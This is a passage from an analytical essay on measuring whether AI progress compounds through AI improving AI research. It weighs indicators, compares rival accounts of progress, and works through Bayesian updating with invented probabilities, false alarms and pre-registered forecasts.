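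| Progress per unit of experimental compute | Experiments yield more | Unknown; experiments per researcher at a record at OpenAI | 18–24 months | One lucky discovery; a backlog of old ideas |
| AI's share of advances, weighted by gain | Experiments yield more | Unknown | 18–24 months | AI gets credit for human ideas |
| AI-made data, kernels or architectures in the next model | Efficiency grows faster | 52× on Anthropic's small training task | 12–18 months; less for chips | One-off savings; gains that fade at scale |
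| Algorithmic efficiency inside a developer | Efficiency grows faster | Outside estimates of 3× to 10× a year for the industry | 12–18 months | Distillation; easy targets; gains that come from more compute |
| Scores of unreleased models | The next model is better sooner | Progress 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic since October 2025 | Up to a year | Recovery from a slow period; tests that favour easily checked work |

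## Combining the signals into a judgement

An observer with ten indicators will find that some point to feedback and others don't, and that several come from one company in the same few months. To turn the indicators into a probability, the observer can list the rival explanations, estimate how likely each indicator would be under each one, and only then look at the data.

### Four rival accounts

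- **Steady multiplying:** each route improves at its own rate, and the gains multiply.
- **A one-time gain:** something like the arrival of reasoning models sped up progress for a while, and the rate will fall back.
- **Interaction that needs growing compute:** new algorithms are worth more at larger scale, so progress stays fast only while compute grows.
- **Self-sustaining feedback:** AI improves AI research so much that progress would keep speeding up even with staff and compute fixed.

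Several of these accounts could be true together, but their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so each case can count toward only one. One workable rule is to count a case as feedback whenever the acceleration would sustain itself, even if other accounts also apply, and otherwise to assign it to the account that explains most of the recent progress.

The table gives rough predictions for six signals. It uses 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute and assumes tenfold annual growth in the first row.

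| Signal | Steady multiplying | One-time gain | Interaction | Self-sustaining feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the ECI over two years | About 30 points | About 12 points | About 30 points while compute keeps its pace | More than 36 points |
| Gain from one new method at small and large scale | The same | The same | Larger at large scale | No clear prediction |
| Efficiency gains at a small, fixed amount of compute | As fast as at the frontier | Slow down after a jump | Slower than at the frontier | Speed up every year |
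| Rise in the ECI if compute stops growing | About 7 points a year | Less than 6 points a year | About 3 points a year | Slows at first, then speeds up |
| Extra research from one more ECI point | Less than 15% | Less than 15% | Less than 15% | More than 15% |
| Progress per unit of experimental compute | Falls at the usual rate | Rises briefly, then falls | Falls at the usual rate | Falls more slowly each year |

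The public trend can show that a one-time gain has run out, but it can't distinguish steady multiplying from interaction, where a gain depends on scale. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, so does a gain that depends on scale, and both accounts predict a straight line on a log scale. Testing one method at two scales would tell them apart. Measuring progress at fixed compute distinguishes interaction from feedback.

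The fourth row shows how much this difference matters. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year. If the routes simply multiply, all of that improvement continues after compute stops growing, and the ECI rises by 15 × log₁₀ 3, or 7.2 points a year. If only a 1.5-fold improvement would have happened without more compute, the ECI rises by 2.6 points a year.

We would learn much less from a milder slowdown. If compute growth fell from 3.75-fold to twofold a year, the same assumptions would give 11.7 points under steady multiplying and 9.5 under interaction. That 2.2-point gap is about as large as the error in the measured trend.

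### Which published signals bear on compounding

Most people who publish lists of signals want to know how soon powerful AI will arrive, not whether the routes to it compound. A signal is evidence about compounding only if we would expect different readings in two worlds that are progressing equally fast today, one with feedback and one without.

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow and a fast scenario and looks for public signs that would distinguish them. Newman considers AI's effect on AI research the most important sign but doubts that anyone outside the leading companies would see it. Most of his other signs, such as whether people use AI agents for longer tasks and whether data centre spending keeps growing, concern speed. Growth in data centre spending would be evidence of feedback only if better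 AI brought in the money to pay for it.

Two of his signs are more useful here. One is whether the methods behind reasoning models start to work on tasks without clear right and wrong answers. If they don't, people will still have to do the messier parts of research, and those parts will limit the loop. The other is whether there is at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. A regular series of one-time gains would look like steady progress, so to detect compounding we would want to know whether breakthroughs are coming closer together.

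*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 indicators from a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It marks three as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the measured pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. Of these, only the pace of research bears directly on compounding, and only if we compare it with growth in staff and compute.

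A less prominent item on the list, whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, may be more informative. If they do, research may go very fast without ever running on its own.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Its signatories include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories want governments to require companies to report the four figures in the last row of the table, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

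| List | Signals that bear on compounding | Signals that mainly show speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newman | AI's effect on AI research; reasoning on tasks without clear answers; intervals between breakthroughs | Use of agents; longer tasks; wider adoption; larger models; data-centre spending |
| Toner and colleagues | Pace of research compared with its inputs; division of spending; new tasks for people | Length of tasks; benchmarks for coding and experiments |
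| Chan and colleagues | Division of spending and compute; researchers' use of time; trials of people with and without AI | Scores on research benchmarks |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in algorithmic efficiency; division of spending; AI's share of advances | Growth in training compute and data |
| GovAI | Share of research that AI does; division of spending; use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | Pace of progress |

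Every list except Newman's includes the division of research spending, because it helps show how much of any speed-up a developer simply paid for. Chan and colleagues add that no single metric is reliable, but that several together can offset one another's weaknesses. Metrics that share a weakness don't do this, so it matters how we combine them.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

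odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a signal if feedback is strong, divided by the chance of seeing it if feedback is not strong. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose we start with a 20% probability of strong feedback, or odds of 1 to 4. Then AI's share of research rises sharply at one developer, and so does the amount of code each engineer produces.

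| What we see | Chance if feedback is strong | Chance if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research rises | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Code per engineer rises | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Both, if they are independent | 36% | 6% | 6 |
| Both, given that they share a cause | 48% | 12% | 4 |

If the signals were independent, their ratios would multiply to 6, raising the odds to 6 to 4 and the probability to 60%. But a better coding model would raise both numbers with or without strong feedback, so the second signal adds less evidence once we have seen the first. The joint ratio is therefore 4, which gives odds of 4 to 4 and a probability of 50%. If the second signal only repeated the first, the joint ratio would stay at 3 and the probability would be 43%.

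The practical rule is to group signals by cause before multiplying anything. Several readings from the same company after a single model release belong in one group. A speed-up in another company's training efficiency, measured by outsiders, would belong in a different group.

The starting probability matters too. With the same joint ratio of 4, a starting probability of 5% would rise to 17%, and one of 50% would rise to 80%. A starting value near zero would be hard to defend. A METR research note (2026), which shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute. It finds none of the evidence overwhelming and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

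The absence of a signal is also evidence, but we have to allow for the delay before feedback shows up. The invented probabilities here are for a public trend that stays within 20% of its expected path. Both updates start from the first column.

| Account | Starting probability | Chance of a straight trend for 12 months | Probability afterwards | Chance for 24 months | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
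| Steady multiplying | 35% | 90% | 40% | 90% | 51% |
| One-time gain | 20% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Interaction | 25% | 90% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Self-sustaining feedback | 20% | 80% | 21% | 30% | 10% |

If progress follows a straight line for a year, the probability of strong feedback is almost unchanged. The result mainly counts against a one-time gain, after which progress should have slowed. If progress stays on that line for two years, the probability of strong feedback halves.

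### False alarms

A surge in spending can look like a feedback loop. The AI spending of OpenAI's median researcher rose from about $150 a day in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. One new model could cause such a jump without any feedback. We can check for feedback by comparing the growth in research results with the growth in spending, and seeing whether results keep speeding up after spending levels off.

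Developers can also raise benchmark scores by training for the tests. Private tasks that no developer has seen provide a check on this. If a model gains 10 points on the public tests but only 4 on equally difficult private ones, only the 4 points should count.

A public gain can be real even when the private score is low. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. A loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could speed up while most other work progressed at the same rate as before. Training efficiency helps to distinguish a real gain in AI research ability from the effect of training for the tests. If the gain is real, developers should soon need less compute to reach the same performance, which training for the tests would not achieve.

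Companies may also count output that nobody uses. An agent can write many experiments that researchers never read, or code that they delete a month later. A company could instead count only the changes that remain in the recipe for its next model. METR used a similar check in its study of NanoGPT training, a public contest to train a small language model faster. The contest's maintainer judged whether the agents' changes were good enough to accept.

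Even useful output can mislead if it comes from easy early gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The agent's first results may be impressive, but they don't show that it can make the harder improvements.

The check is to start from work people have already improved. According to The Decoder, contributors to the NanoGPT contest had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average of about 4.4% a step. METR gave six AI models a version from near the end of that series and let each spend up to $10,000. Agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far. A run of large improvements from such a late starting point would be much better evidence than a big speed-up of a program nobody had optimised.

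### Missed cases

Public data won't show an acceleration if developers keep their best models to themselves. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside. Developers could disclose the gap between their best internal model and their best public one, and when each finished training. Outsiders can sometimes infer from indirect signs that a new model exists, as Willison did from the jump in spending, but they can't infer how good it is.

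Slow development cycles can hide feedback even when nobody is keeping secrets. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected how long each round of feedback takes. Suppose an extra gain in capability becomes 1.5 times as large with each new generation of models. After two years, the gain is about 26 times as large if a generation takes three months, but only 2.25 times as large if it takes a year. Measuring progress per generation as well as per year would show that the feedback is equally strong in both cases.

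A temporary shortage of compute can also cancel out the benefit of AI. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity while the compute available for experiments falls to 60% of its earlier level. If labour has an elasticity of one-third and compute two-thirds, research effort becomes

2^(1/3) × 0.6^(2/3) = 0.90

times what it was. Someone who looked only at results would see a 10% decline and conclude that AI wasn't helping. Without AI, the shortage would have cut research effort to 0.71, so AI raised it by 26%. The check is to compare results with what the available compute would have produced before, and to see whether research rebounds when the shortage ends.

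Another possible mistake is to test only one loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better AI finds cheaper ways to run finished models. A developer can then run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the next model's training.

The loops' strengths add up. In an invented example, the main loop has a strength of 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Suppose 1% more AI research labour speeds up improvements in training by 0.1%, and 1% better training algorithms speed up improvements in running costs by 0.5%. If past discoveries and each area's own loops leave gaps of 0.4 in training and 0.5 in running costs, the second loop adds

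(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.25

and the total is 1.05. Tracking the cost of running internal agents as well as training efficiency would reveal this. The NanoGPT results suggest that the second loop is weak for now, because extra spending on agents soon stopped helping.

Randomised trials can miss a speed-up if the people who benefit most stay out of them. METR (2026) found signs that newer models speed up software developers materially, unlike the early-2025 models in its first trial. But some developers declined to join the follow-up or withheld some of their tasks. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data and now considers the method unreliable. Future trials should at least record who declines and which tasks people withhold.

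### When both sides can explain the same data

Toner and colleagues conclude that new evidence may not settle the dispute over how far and how fast AI will progress, because each side has assumptions that let it explain away contrary results. The CSET workshop in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off below human ability in at least some important areas.

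When AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer, and expects a sudden improvement once developers fix it. They also disagree when AI takes over more research tasks. The person who expects fast progress thinks this will speed up the automation of the rest. The person who expects slow progress replies that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

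The two sides disagree about the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose both start with a 20% probability that feedback is strong, then see AI's share of research rise. The first side thinks this rise had a 60% chance if feedback is strong and 10% if it isn't, so the ratio is 6 and its probability rises to 60%. The second side accepts the 60% but thinks the rise had a 50% chance even without strong feedback, so the ratio is 1.2 and its probability rises only to 23%. Both calculations are correct, and more readings of the same indicator would keep widening the gap.

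The best answer is for both sides to publish predictions before the results arrive. METR (2025) tried a version of this with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, estimated what would follow from several hypothetical test results. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

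If that happens, it will favour the experts' view by 20 to 8, or 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 92 to 80, or 1.15 to 1. A prediction like this could leave the two groups almost as far apart in 2029 as they are now. Questions with earlier deadlines, on which the two groups differ more, would be better. The probabilities below are again invented.

| Result by an agreed date | Probability from someone who expects feedback | Probability from someone who expects a plateau | If it happens | If it doesn't |
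|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of a developer's research | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 for feedback | 2 to 1 for a plateau |
| Efficiency at fixed compute improves at least sixfold in a year | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for feedback | 1.8 to 1 for a plateau |
| The ECI beats its expected two-year rise by more than 20% | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for feedback | 2.3 to 1 for a plateau |

The first question would attract the most attention, but a positive result would hardly help settle the matter, because both sides expect it. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even if this happens, it might not settle the matter either, because each successor might be only a little better than the last, and progress might not speed up.

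Both sides should also write down in advance which excuses they will accept, and for how long. Someone who blames poor software for a model's trouble with a mouse and keyboard could name the improvement that would fix it, and agree to drop the excuse if the model still fails six months after developers make it. Someone who thinks AI has taken over only the easy tasks could name three hard ones, and agree to treat feedback as more likely if AI does them reliably within two years.
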